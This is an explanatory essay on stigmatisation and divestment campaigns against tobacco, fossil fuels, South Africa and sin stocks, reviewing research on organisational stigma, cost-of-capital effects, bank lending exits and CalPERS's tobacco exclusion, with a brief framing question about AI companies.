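# Stigmatisation and divestment campaigns against tobacco, arms and cryptocurrency, and whether they could slow AI

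## What a stigmatisation campaign is and how it is meant to work

A stigmatisation campaign is an organised effort to make a company or industry morally disreputable, so that investors, banks, customers, employees and politicians avoid it. Campaigners have targeted tobacco, alcohol, gambling, weapons, companies doing business in apartheid South Africa and, since the early 2010s, fossil fuels. Cryptocurrency has drawn similar treatment, and critics of the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) could use the same methods. The target is usually a lawful business, and the campaign often runs alongside attempts to tax or restrict it by law.

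### Stigma, and how it attaches to an organisation

In ancient Greece, a stigma was a burn or scar inflicted on someone as a sign of low moral standing and a warning to others. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word its modern sense of a "deeply discrediting" attribute that makes other people see its bearer as tainted. An employer who learns of an applicant's criminal conviction, for example, may stop considering them. Goffman also counted bodily conditions and membership of a race or religion as stigmas. *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) argues that most organisational stigma comes from conduct, including the choice of business.

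"A General Theory of Organizational Stigma" defines organisational stigma as a label that leads a particular group of people to see an organisation as having a deep-seated flaw that discredits it and strips it of its individuality. The loss of individuality separates stigma from a bad reputation. Travellers who think an airline is unpunctual are judging it on its own record, whereas people who stigmatise a cigarette maker see it as one more tobacco company and barely notice its good management or generous pensions.

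Stigma is also specific to a particular group. Labour activists in the United States called the retailer Wal-Mart evil at a time when many of its customers and many financial analysts admired it. *Organizational Stigma* (Hudson, Patterson and Dong, 2025), a recent overview of the field, likewise treats stigma as a judgement that exists in an audience. A company that campaigners hate can therefore lose very little if its lenders, employees and customers do not share the feeling.

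Devers and colleagues propose that a label starts with a few people who consider a practice both serious and avoidable, and becomes a stigma once enough members of their group accept it for the belief to sustain itself. They expect this to happen more readily in groups whose members think alike, and when the accuser has high standing. The paper does not test these propositions, but they would explain why campaigners work so hard to win over institutions such as Harvard or a large church.

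*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) also distinguishes event stigma from core stigma. Event stigma follows a scandal or accident, and an organisation can recover from it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, shareholders forced Exxon to put an environmentalist on its board, which made sense as a repair because the complaint was about something the company had done. Recovery is not assured, however. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost numerous clients after its failed audit of Enron and no longer exists. Core stigma attaches to the organisation's purpose, and the organisation cannot recover from it. *Amplifying Stigmatization* (Dong, Hudson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GEO Group, which runs prisons for profit. Many Americans object to anyone profiting from imprisonment, so better-run prisons would answer only part of the complaint.

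GEO's case also shows how stigma spreads to a company's partners, an effect Goffman called courtesy stigma. In February 2013 Florida Atlantic University announced that GEO would pay $6 million over twelve years to put its name on the football stadium. Students protested under the name "Owlcatraz", the national press took up the story, and both the university and the company were criticised for months. Fear of such criticism can be enough to keep partners away. In the 1990s more than half of the charities to which the cigarette maker Philip Morris offered grants turned the money down.

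Even so, organisations with a core stigma often last for decades. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, found that men's bathhouses survived by shielding their customers, suppliers and regulators from exposure, and took more elaborate precautions where their surroundings were more hostile.

### What investors can do

Divestment means selling a company's shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, on moral grounds. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), a University of Oxford report, distinguishes it from selling in expectation of poor profits. An exclusion screen is a standing rule that a fund will hold no company in a named line of business, such as cigarettes or landmines. In engagement, the investor keeps the shares and uses votes, resolutions and meetings to try to change the company.

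A company that sells or closes its own disreputable operation is making a business exit, which differs from divestment, where shareholders sell their shares. People often confuse the two when they talk about South Africa. Most of the money that campaigners moved in that case came from companies giving up operations there, and much less came from shareholders selling shares.

People who want the same result have long disagreed about whether investors should sell their shares or keep them and press companies to change, which is known as engagement. *Divestment*, a 2020 report by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers for the University of Cambridge, sets out both sides for fossil fuels. Supporters of selling argued that stigma counteracts the industry's political power and makes new laws easier to pass, and that years of engagement had not produced change at the scale or speed required. Opponents replied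 that engagement could draw on the companies' own capabilities, and that a university that sells its shares gives up its votes to someone who cares less about the climate. Selling can also cost more than the size of the holding suggests. Only 2.8% of Cambridge's endowment fund was in fossil fuels, but its managers invested through outside funds, and the university's investment office estimated that full divestment would mean giving up that model, at a cost of about £40 million a year.

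A consumer boycott differs from all of these because a customer who stops buying takes revenue away from the company at once. An investor who sells a share takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. The sale matters to the company only if it affects its share price, its next round of fundraising or its reputation. Regulation, such as a tax or a ban, binds everybody, including firms whose owners and customers feel no shame, whereas divestment and boycotts bind only the people who choose to join.

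### Five routes from disrepute to a slower industry

The first way a campaign could work is by raising a company's cost of capital, which is the return its investors demand. A company goes ahead with a project only if it expects to earn more than that. If enough investors stay away, those who remain may be able to demand a higher return. The company would then pay more interest than a firm of equal financial risk in a respectable industry and, more importantly, shelve projects that such a firm would have built. The effect of share sales alone depends on how many other investors are ready to buy. Quigley and colleagues note that most new money for fossil fuels comes from bank loans and bonds anyway.

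A bad reputation may also drive away customers. If it did, the quantity sold would fall by more than changes in price, tax and income can explain, and would fall most where the campaign is most prominent. Sometimes the threat of lost sales is enough to change what a company does. The cosmetics company Revlon left South Africa after customer groups credibly threatened a boycott. A campaign is likely to have less effect on smokers, who are addicted, or on the sales of an arms maker whose customers are governments.

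A third way a campaign might work is by discouraging people from working in the industry. If talented people did not want to be associated with it, its firms would have to pay more than others for the same skills, their vacancies would stay open longer, and recruits would turn down offers, citing the nature of the work. This would slow the industry only if the people who took the jobs instead were less able or too few. Ansar and colleagues include potential employees among those a bad image scares away, but do not quantify the effect.

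A stigmatised company may lose access to supplies and credit, as well as pay more for capital, because suppliers and banks can refuse to deal with it at any price. Signs of this would include cancelled contracts, closed accounts, shorter loans and demands for cash in advance. The clearest example is bankruptcy, which carried a stigma in the 1980s. Some suppliers of failing computer firms had already secured payment on delivery, but once the bankruptcy became public, several of them stopped shipping parts and others sent defective ones. South Africa is a larger case. US banks stopped making new loans there in 1985, and the share of the country's foreign debt due within a year rose from 56% in 1982 to 82% in 1986. Ansar and colleagues, who reproduce these debt figures from Richard Knight, call the evidence inconclusive because Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and several other countries had debt crises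 in the same decade. They think refusals by a few banks hurt most where there are few other lenders.

The last route is political. An industry in good standing has political allies who listen to it and block hostile bills. If a bad reputation drove those allies away, politicians would return its donations and avoid its events, public bodies would exclude it from tenders and licences, and bills that used to fail in committee would pass. This route can affect firms that the others can't, because a law also applies to firms with indifferent owners, loyal customers and plenty of cash.

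### The Oxford framework

Ansar and colleagues wrote their report to forecast what the campaign against fossil fuels would achieve, and many later arguments about divestment use its terms. They divide a campaign's effects into direct and indirect ones. The direct effects of selling are lower demand for the shares, fewer lenders and a higher cost of capital. The indirect effects come through stigma, when the campaign changes what everyone else expects to happen to the industry.

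They also describe campaigns as moving in three waves. In the first, religious bodies and organisations close to the issue sell small holdings, which attracts wide attention. In 1980, Protestant and Catholic churches pledged to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa. Health bodies such as the American Cancer Society were the first to sell tobacco holdings. Universities, cities and some other public institutions follow in the second wave, and earlier research treats the decisions of famous American universities as a tipping point. In the third, the campaign spreads abroad and reaches large pension funds, and it becomes normal across the wider market to screen out the targeted investments.

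The report finds that the direct effects of divestment are small. University endowments and public pension funds together held at most about $600 billion of oil and gas shares, in an industry worth around $4 trillion, and past campaigns had moved only a fraction of the money they might have. Investors with no moral objection would buy whatever shares came up for sale, since the companies' earnings had not changed. The report allows for two exceptions. Coal companies are small and their shares trade less freely, so buyers are harder to find. A higher cost of capital could also stop marginal projects, such as a mine in a difficult location, without endangering the company that planned it.

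The case for indirect effects rests on a simple calculation. If a company is certain to receive $1,100 in a year and investors discount future money at 10% a year, the payment is worth $1,000 today. If investors come to believe the company has only a 70% chance of receiving it, its value drops to $700. For a higher cost of capital alone to cause the same drop, the discount rate would have to rise from 10% to 57%. A campaign that persuades investors to expect a carbon tax can therefore lower a company's value far more than one that persuades them to sell for moral reasons, and it also works on investors who have no moral objection to the company.

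The report concludes from this that stigma is the most far-reaching threat to fossil fuel companies, and that the direct effects "pale in comparison", though it does not expect stigma to put them out of business. This was a forecast based on nine earlier campaigns, which the report calls a small sample. There was little to measure in the fossil fuel campaign itself, which had begun in 2010 and become national only in 2012.

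The evidence is weaker than the report's confident wording suggests. The report states that campaigners lobbied successfully for restrictive laws in almost every campaign it reviewed, yet its summary of outcomes has no entry for indirect effects in four of the nine cases (biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power and pornography). Its only attempt to measure the size of the effect compares ExxonMobil with the Russian oil company Rosneft. Rosneft pumped slightly more oil, but in June 2013 the market valued it at $88 billion against ExxonMobil's $407 billion, and the report attributes the gap to the stigma of weak corporate governance. But an investor with no moral objections might also pay less for a company controlled by the Russian state. The calculation about probabilities is sound, but how often a campaign shifts those probabilities, and by how much, was still an open question in 2013.

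### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Campaigners and their critics often mean different things when they say a campaign "worked". They may mean that the target's reputation worsened, its share price fell, its industry shrank or the harm decreased, and any one of these can happen without the others.

BP's reputation suffered after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and it dropped out of a well-known ranking of the world's top hundred brands. But it went on drilling, and in October 2011 it received approval for a new deepwater operation in the same waters. In the case of tobacco, the number of cigarettes sold in rich countries has fallen for years, which is good for health there, but higher prices and new markets abroad kept the companies' cash flows growing. The tobacco campaign would therefore look like a failure if judged by share price, but perhaps not if judged by the number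 of cigarettes sold in rich countries.

An industry can also shrink under some owners while growing under others. Campaigners pressed investors to drop oil companies working in Sudan during the atrocities in Darfur, and the US Congress passed a law supporting them in 2007. Patey found, in a study quoted by Ansar and colleagues, that the oil kept flowing thanks to China and three Asian national oil companies. Total output and who controls it are what matter to anyone concerned about the harm, and the fortunes of the firms that campaigners can reach are a poor guide to either.

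### Why the effect of stigma is hard to isolate

An industry tends to face taxes, lawsuits and bans in the same years that it falls into disrepute, and each can cause the other. In the mid-1990s the US Food and Drug Administration moved to regulate tobacco, Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and several public pension funds sold their tobacco shares. The funds sold partly because the prospect of regulation had made the shares look risky, so the sales cannot be credited to the campaign alone.

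Stigma can also help bring about political action. The finance scholar Meir Statman credits calls for tobacco divestment with rallying supporters behind the political action that brought taxes and settlements worth many billions. If he is right, a tobacco tax is partly an effect of stigma, and a study that compares places with equal taxes will miss much of stigma's effect. But if the medical evidence would have produced the tax anyway, crediting it to stigma overstates stigma's effect. A correlation between disrepute and falling sales is consistent with both explanations.

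Better evidence comes from cases where people withdrew without legal or financial pressure, or where firms under the same laws met with different degrees of disapproval. The charities that refused Philip Morris's grants are one example, since they gave up money and no law required them to. But the company lost only a chance to give money away, and its cigarette sales did not depend on that.

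## Does selling shares raise a company's cost of capital?

When a fund sells its tobacco shares, investors with no moral objection will buy them, since the companies' expected profits have not changed. The price may still settle a little lower, because the buyers end up with more tobacco stock than they would otherwise choose. Suppose tobacco makes up 1% of the stock market and everyone holds it in that proportion. If half of all investors then refuse to own it, the other half must put 2% of their money into it, since the number of shares has not changed. A court ruling against the cigarette makers would now cost them twice as much. They will take on the extra risk only if they expect a higher return, which means paying less for the same future profits. For the companies, that higher expected return is a higher cost of capital.

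Only risk specific to the industry matters here. Tobacco shares also fall in a general crash, but an investor can offset that risk by holding fewer other shares. Selling shares in airlines, for example, does not offset the risk of a ruling against cigarette makers.

### How large the effect should be

Financial economists usually answer this with a model in which investors like a high expected return and dislike variance, which is the square of volatility and measures how widely returns swing around their average. Each investor has a degree of risk aversion, A, which sets how much extra return they want for accepting more variance. Let v be the part of the variance in the industry's returns that it does not share with the rest of the market, and let a be the expected return an investor earns for bearing that part of the risk.

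An investor who puts a fraction x of their wealth into the industry gains a × x in expected return. Against this, the model sets a penalty for risk of ½ × A × v × x². Because the penalty depends on the square of x, the first few shares add almost no risk and later ones add more. Raising x slightly brings in a and costs A × v × x, so the investor stops buying at the point where

a = A × v × x

If nobody objects to the industry, everyone holds it in proportion to its share of the market, w, and the return they require is A × v × w. Now suppose that investors with a fraction e of all capital exclude it. The remaining investors have 1 − e of the capital and must hold all the shares, so each of them puts w/(1 − e) of their wealth into the industry. The return they require rises to A × v × w/(1 − e). Subtracting what investors required before the exclusion leaves

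extra required return = A × w × v × e/(1 − e)

This is an approximation, because a lower share price also slightly changes the industry's weight in the market and its measured risk.

For an industry about the size of tobacco, take 1% of the market and an unshared volatility of 15% a year, which gives a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. Set risk aversion at 3, and suppose that investors with 15.6% of all capital stay away, so that e/(1 − e) is 0.156/0.844, or 0.1848. The extra return is then

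3 × 0.01 × 0.0225 × 0.1848 = 0.0001247

or about 1.2 hundredths of a percentage point a year. A company planning a $1 billion factory at an 8% cost of capital needs the factory to earn $80 million a year. After the exclusion it would need about $125,000 more, which is far too little to change the decision.

The effect grows slowly at first and then steeply as more investors join. If investors holding half of all capital exclude the industry, the extra return is only 0.07 percentage points. It rises to 0.27 points when they hold four-fifths, and to a full point at about 94%.

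### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, who asked what happens when socially conscious investors avoid "dirty" companies in general. Their formula has the same form as the one above. They infer investors' dislike of risk from the market risk premium, the extra return that shares have earned over safe assets, and they measure the unshared part of the risk through the correlation, ρ, between dirty shares and clean ones:

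extra required return ≈ market risk premium × dirty share of the market × e/(1 − e) × (1 − ρ²)

The two versions give the same result when dirty shares are about as volatile as the market. Their figures also imply a risk aversion of roughly 2.7, close to the 3 in the tobacco example.

In a 2023 presentation of the work, Berk and van Binsbergen assume a risk premium of 6%. They define dirty companies as those in a broad US share index that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its ethical version, FTSE4Good. These companies made up 27% of the market by value, and their shares had a correlation of 0.93 with those of clean companies. About 2% of the money in mutual funds was in funds that invest on environmental or social grounds. From these figures, they estimate an effect on the cost of capital of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

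The effect stays small under other assumptions. Industry groups that promote socially conscious investing put its share of the market as high as 33%, and at that share the effect rises to 10.6 basis points. If only shares that no socially conscious mutual fund holds are counted as dirty, the effect is 0.79 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who exclude dirty shares would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

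Avoiding a quarter of the stock market has so little effect on the cost of capital because the returns on dirty and clean shares are highly correlated. A large mixed portfolio of dirty shares behaves much like a large mixed portfolio of clean ones, so other investors will swap clean shares for dirty ones in return for a tiny discount. Shares in a single industry such as tobacco are harder to replace, but there are also far fewer of them for other investors to absorb.

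They also tested the prediction on real prices, using changes to the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021. If exclusion matters, a company's shares should rise when it enters this ethical index and fall when it leaves. Shares rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even that rise would mean a very small change in the cost of capital, because a share price reflects many years of profits.

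The test supports their argument at the present scale of investing, but it can't show what a much larger campaign would do. The Vanguard fund that tracks the index, the largest of its kind, held $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion. Trades by a fund that small would hardly move prices under any theory.

### The South African boycott

The campaign against apartheid was larger and much more famous. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had sold shares over South Africa, according to *Does Divestment Work?*, an article reposted by NextBillion. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how share prices responded to news of pressure from legislators or shareholders, or of a company's decision to leave South Africa. They found little discernible effect on banks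 and corporations with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets.

Their explanation is that the companies had very little business in South Africa. If a multinational earns 1% of its profits in a country, losing all of them would lower its value by about 1%, and ordinary daily movements in its share price could easily hide that. We can therefore infer little from this result about a company whose main product is what campaigners object to. The result also concerns securities prices, whereas US banks' refusal to make new loans in 1985 hit South African borrowers directly.

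Teoh and colleagues found weak evidence that institutions owned more of a company's shares after it left South Africa. Some funds had apparently avoided these companies and then returned. If so, other investors had held the shares in the meantime without any visible discount, as the formula predicts. The article NextBillion reposted quotes the study as suggesting that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

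### The case of sin stocks

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found much larger effects, and is the study that supporters of divestment have most reason to cite. It compared the shares of 193 US alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies ("sin stocks") with those of companies selling food, soft drinks, entertainment, restaurant meals and hotel rooms. Between 1965 and 2006 the sin stocks returned 0.26 percentage points more a month, after adjustment for four well-known patterns in share returns. A second method, which compared individual companies and controlled for factors such as size and past returns, gave a difference of 0.29 points.

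Tobacco companies might have distorted these figures, because they came through a wave of lawsuits better than investors had feared. Leaving them out reduced the gap to 0.21 percentage points a month, or about 2.5 percentage points a year. Hong and Kacperczyk found the same gap in a separate sample of 112 sin stocks in Canada and seven European countries, where tobacco firms had faced much less litigation. Both estimates passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. A pension fund that excludes the industry gives up this extra return.

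Ownership of sin stocks is consistent with the idea that disapproval keeps some investors away. Institutions held about 23% of the typical sin company and 28% of a comparable one. The shortfall was concentrated among banks, insurers, pension funds, universities and similar institutions that are exposed to public scrutiny. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers, including hedge funds, showed no clear aversion. If sin stocks were simply bad investments, these professional investors would probably avoid them too.

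Investors priced sin companies 15–20% below similar firms, relative to measures such as earnings and book value. Hong and Kacperczyk calculate that this discount corresponds to an extra return of about 2% a year, consistent with what shareholders actually earned.

This is hard to reconcile with the tobacco example, in which exclusion adds 0.012% a year to returns. The gap that Hong and Kacperczyk measured is about 200 times as large. Either the simple model leaves out something important, or most of the extra return has another cause.

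The model leaves out the work of finding and researching a neglected share. Hong and Kacperczyk point to a calculation by Petajisto, in which the bargain hunters are fund managers who charge their clients 1–1.5% a year and buy a share only when it is cheap enough to cover those fees. Putting an extra tenth of a company's shares on the market can then lower the price by 15%. Sin companies did attract less research. An average of 1.3 analysts followed each one, against 1.7 for a typical company.

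Hong and Kacperczyk also calculate a gap of about 2% a year with only 10–15% of investors staying away. They assume that the excluders are big institutions, which can tolerate far more risk than the individuals left holding the shares, and that a sin company's cash flows are twice as volatile as those of other firms. With 10% of investors excluding, the exclusion itself accounts for about half a percentage point. The rest is compensation for the extra volatility, which investors would want even if none of them had moral objections. Even the half point depends on an unshared volatility of more than 50% a year, over three times the figure in the tobacco example.

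Blitz and Fabozzi, in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), found instead that high profitability and slow expansion together account for the extra return on sin stocks. Shares in companies with either trait have tended to earn high returns in every kind of industry, and neither trait is among the four patterns that Hong and Kacperczyk adjusted for. If Blitz and Fabozzi are right, a soap manufacturer with the same finances as a cigarette maker would have earned its shareholders just as high a return.

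However, a company with a high cost of capital will turn down more projects and so expand slowly, which means that adjusting for slow expansion could remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Profitability is harder to explain by a high cost of capital, and the 2.5% is best read as an upper limit on the effect of disapproval. The true figure may be close to zero.

If investors abandon an industry, its share price should fall first, and people who buy at the lower price should then earn higher returns. Between 1947 and 1965, as evidence about smoking and cancer accumulated and tobacco lost respectability, tobacco shares trailed the market by about 3% a year, or about 40% in total. Hong and Kacperczyk consider this consistent with a change in norms, but warn that the industry's prospects also changed over the same period. Even investors with no moral objection to tobacco would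 have paid less for the shares after learning that smoking kills.

Sin companies seem to have partly avoided any disadvantage in the stock market by borrowing more. Relative to the market value of their shares, they used about 19% more debt than a typical company. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that lending suited investors who cared about appearances, because US funds had to disclose their shareholdings but not their corporate bonds, and bank loans were even harder to trace.

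### When banks refuse to lend

A company that depends on borrowing is more exposed when lenders start to refuse it. A bank loan provides new money, and when it falls due the company must repay it or find another lender. There may be few to choose from, since lending to a coal mine or power station takes specialist knowledge. If only ten banks can do it and eight of them stop, the share of useful capital closed to the company is closer to 80% than to 2%.

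Coal is the main test. Many banks have adopted policies to end or limit lending to the industry, and Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied the effects on coal companies. Firms exposed to the policies obtained less financing, and other lenders and kinds of funding made up little of the loss. Their coal power plants were more likely to close. In the 2024 draft, they estimated that the policies had cut emissions by one gigatonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The journal version lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatonnes, which is still more than the United Kingdom emits in a year.

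Financing conditions for coal companies can change quickly. In 2020 Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian mining company Whitehaven Coal, was confident about its relationships with banks. ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal* recounts his complaint three years later that a coal producer found it increasingly difficult to raise money from outside.

Gas and renewable power were also replacing coal in these years, so a fall in lending or in the number of plants would be weak evidence that the policies had an effect. The link with each firm's exposure to the policies is stronger evidence, because cheap gas affects coal plants whichever bank their owner uses. That link could still be misleading if the banks that stopped lending to coal first happened to have lent to the owners of the oldest plants.

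The evidence on coal is mixed. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied bank policies that limited lending to companies engaged in mountaintop removal, which means blasting away the top of a mountain to reach the coal. Banks introduced these limits at different times, so the researchers could compare companies before and after, and they found no meaningful changes. A limit aimed at one mining method may be easier to get around than a refusal to finance coal at all, though the difference in results could have other causes.

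Thinly traded shares, such as those of the small coal companies for which Ansar and colleagues made an exception, might behave more like loans than like shares in a large cigarette company. We can't use the sin-stock study to test this, because Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin stocks cost almost the same to trade as other US shares.

### Whether dearer capital makes a company behave better

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, find that polluting firms tend to become significantly dirtier when their financing becomes more expensive, and that firms that are already green barely change when theirs becomes cheaper. A campaign that does raise a polluter's cost of capital would therefore tend to have the opposite effect from the one many investors hope for, which is that the company will clean up to win them back, or at least shrink.

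For example, a steelmaker could replace an old furnace with a cleaner one for $100 million and save $11 million a year on fuel indefinitely. At a 10% cost of capital, those savings are worth $110 million, so the company buys the new furnace. At 12%, they are worth only $92 million, so it keeps the old one. Cleaner equipment usually costs a lot at the start and pays back slowly, so it is among the first investments companies drop when capital is expensive.

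Green firms also have very little pollution to cut. In a 2023 version of their paper, Hartzmark and Shue note that a 1% change in emissions at a polluting firm matters far more than a 100% change at a typical green one. Yet sustainable investors tend to look at percentage reductions, so a software company can win their approval by halving its already tiny emissions, while a heavy polluter that makes a small but costly improvement usually stays on the exclusion list.

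This is a serious objection to divestment from polluters, but it depends on campaigners being able to raise the cost of capital. It also leaves open what happens to total pollution. A company might run its remaining plants in a dirtier way and still pollute less overall because it has closed others, and Green and Vallee found that plants closed and emissions fell. The outcome may depend on whether a firm pays somewhat more for capital or cannot get it at all.

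The objection is weaker for tobacco. Hong and Kacperczyk observe that sin companies can do little to reform, because people object to the product itself. A cigarette maker has no equivalent of the cleaner furnace to postpone when capital becomes more expensive. It could build less, but its existing factories would still be worth running.

### Selling or voting

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare divestment with engagement in *Exit versus Voice*, the main theoretical comparison of the two. They call engagement "voice" and use "exit" for both divestment and consumer boycotts. In their model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while exit does so only if everybody cares a good deal.

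The difference comes from what each choice costs and achieves. Suppose a company could spend $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage to its neighbours. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if it did so, while everyone else would be about $50 million better off in total. A shareholder who values other people's money at a hundred-thousandth of their own would value that gain at $500 and vote in favour. One vote rarely decides the result, but the shareholder loses the $100 only if the proposal passes.

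If the same shareholder sells instead, the share price hardly moves and the damage continues under a new owner. A person who cares only slightly about the neighbours has no good reason to give up a profitable investment for so little effect. Selling works only when many people do it together, but each of them is better off leaving it to the others.

If most shareholders are entirely selfish, the ranking changes and exit becomes more effective than voice. The selfish majority would vote down any proposal that cost them money, but a minority who sell can still put some pressure on the price. Neither usually achieves the best result. The working paper *Exit vs. Voice* (2020) also warns that exit can leave society worse off than if everyone had been selfish, because people's incentives to join a boycott differ from what would benefit society as a whole.

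Berk and van Binsbergen also object that selling shares gives votes to people who care less. They suggest that socially minded investors should instead buy shares to gain votes, or even take control of a company. Another option is to fund worthwhile projects that would lose money and so attract no other backers. They think refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because plenty of other investors will step in, though the coal results suggest that this is not true of every industry.

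The theory assumes that shareholders can put the question to a vote and that managers will obey the result. But a founder who controls most of the votes can ignore the other shareholders, and many shareholder resolutions in the United States are only advisory. Cigarette companies are a harder case because the proposal that would reduce harm the most is to stop selling cigarettes, and shareholders would have to vote to close most of their own business.

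## Tobacco: investors who sold their shares

Investors have been selling tobacco shares on moral grounds since the 1980s, long enough to see how the companies and the investors who sold have fared.

### From health charities to a global pledge

Health bodies were the first to sell their tobacco shares. Harvard University, the campaign's most famous supporter, sold tobacco holdings worth nearly $58 million in 1990. Its president, Derek Bok, said the university did not want to be associated, as a shareholder, with companies whose products put people at substantial and unjustified risk. A university can take that view without expecting the sale to hurt the companies financially.

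Some US state pension funds followed later in the decade, when many states were suing the cigarette companies. Campaigners pointed out that the same states' treasurers were investing in the defendants. Most institutions still kept their shares. In a 2013 report, Ansar and colleagues counted only about 80 that had substantially divested from tobacco, out of some 1,000 that might have.

The campaign then extended from shareholders to banks and insurers. Tobacco Free Portfolios, a non-profit led by the cancer doctor Bronwyn King, asks financial firms to stop investing in tobacco companies, lending to them and insuring them. In September 2018 it launched the Tobacco-Free Finance Pledge with UN agencies and four financial companies, including the insurer AXA and the bank BNP Paribas. Tobacco Free Portfolios' *Global leaders launch Tobacco Free Finance Pledge* (2018) lists more than 120 founding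 signatories and supporters, with over $6.4 trillion under management. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) reports that the pledge had 210 signatories with over $18 trillion by August 2024.

The $18 trillion was about 15.6% of the money that fee-charging funds managed worldwide in 2022. In the earlier tobacco example, which assumed this share, the cost of capital rose by only 0.012 percentage points a year. The real effect may be even smaller, because the $18 trillion includes bonds and property that would never have gone into tobacco shares.

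Signatories also differ in how strictly they apply the pledge. *Institutional investment in addictive industries* (Berret, Marionneau and colleagues, 2024) examined 161 signatories and found that 47% tolerated no revenue from tobacco production. Another 18% set a limit, most often 5% of a company's revenue, and the rest disclosed no figure. The big cigarette makers would exceed nearly all of these limits because they earn most of their revenue from tobacco.

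To find out why these investors exclude whole industries, Berret and colleagues coded 682 statements from reports that 87 of the signatories filed in 2020. The most common justifications were compliance with international standards and the risk to the investor's own reputation. The concern about reputation is consistent with tobacco's disrepute spreading to its shareholders. But many of the statements concerned responsible investment in general, and they were written for the public, so they are weak evidence of investors' private reasons for excluding an industry.

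### What staying out cost CalPERS

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, has published unusually detailed estimates of what its tobacco exclusion cost. It decided to sell its tobacco holdings in 2000 and did so in 2001, when they were worth about $525 million, according to CalMatters (2023). The motive was financial, as CIO's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly* explains: investment staff expected lawsuits over the health effects of smoking to put the industry in serious trouble. They did not foresee that the companies would settle or that, as CIO's *CalPERS Rejects Reinvesting in Tobacco Again* reports, they would go on to make huge profits, helped by new markets abroad.

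The consulting firm Wilshire estimates the cost by comparing two versions of the fund's portfolio, one with the excluded companies and one without. The estimate depends on how tobacco shares performed relative to whatever the fund held in their place. In *Tobacco Divestment Analysis* (2016), Wilshire's Steven Foresti found that excluding tobacco had lost the fund money in 14 of the 16 years to June 2016, counting the last half-year as a full year. The yearly amounts add up to a loss of $2.39 billion. Foresti's headline figure of $3.68 billion also includes the returns the fund would have earned on the missing money.

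This compounding can make the reported loss grow even in a year when excluding tobacco improves the fund's return. At the end of 2012 the cumulative loss was $2.47 billion. In 2013 tobacco shares lagged and excluding them gained the fund $183 million. But the fund as a whole returned 16.2%, and compounding the earlier loss at that rate added about $400 million, so the total rose to $2.68 billion.

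In 2016 CalPERS had too little money to cover its pension promises, and its staff proposed buying tobacco shares again. Health campaigners called this hypocritical because the fund also buys health insurance for a very large number of people. In December the investment committee voted 9 to 3 to stay out of tobacco. It also extended the ban to shares held by outside managers, worth more than $500 million according to CIO. R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers* reports that committee members again presented the decision as financial.

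The anti-smoking organisation Truth Initiative, in *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*, argued that the forgone returns were not the only consideration, because smoking costs California $13.29 billion a year in health care. That cost supports selling the shares only if the sale reduces smoking, since a change of owner does not otherwise lower health care spending.

The committee's timing turned out to be good. Daniel Ingram, also of Wilshire, calculated in *Review of Divestment Programs* (2021) that the exclusion had gained $856 million between early 2017 and June 2020. This is the source of later statements that it had begun to pay. Over the whole period since 2001 it was still $3.69 billion behind, according to CalPERS's *Five-Year Divestment Review* (2021), and Foresti (2022), in *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments*, found a larger total two years later. The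 figures are consistent once their dates are attached:

| Period | Estimated effect of the tobacco exclusion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to June 2016 | $3.68 billion loss | Foresti (2016) |
| 2001 to June 2018 | $3.58 billion loss | CIO |
| 2001 to June 2020 | $3.69 billion loss | CalPERS |
| Early 2017 to June 2020 | $0.86 billion gain | Ingram |
| 2001 to June 2022 | $4.27 billion loss | Foresti (2022) |
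| April 2021 to June 2022 | $0.19 billion loss | Foresti (2022) |

In a later argument over fossil fuels, both sides chose dates that suited them. Officials at CalPERS and its sister fund for teachers said that earlier exclusions had cost pensioners $8 or $9 billion, apparently counting only up to June 2016. The campaign group Fossil Free California responded by citing a Wilshire statement that every active exclusion had made money up to June 2020. DeSmog's *As California Considers Dropping Fossil Fuels from Major Pension Funds* (2022) quotes this statement without its starting date, which for tobacco was early 2017.

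The loss equalled 1% of the fund's value over more than 21 years to June 2022. That is roughly 0.05 percentage points a year, which is small for an investor, but the total is still billions of dollars for the public employers who have to make up any shortfall.

CalPERS staff had reviewed the exclusion again in March 2021. Four of their five ways of judging the industry's prospects favoured tobacco shares, yet they concluded that either buying back in or staying out would be prudent. The committee stayed out, and the exclusion lost money over the next fifteen months. Staff had been pessimistic about tobacco shares in 2000 and interested in buying them back in 2016, and both views had proved badly timed. Ingram told the committee that Wilshire did not forecast returns for individual industries, because it had no special insight into which would do better.

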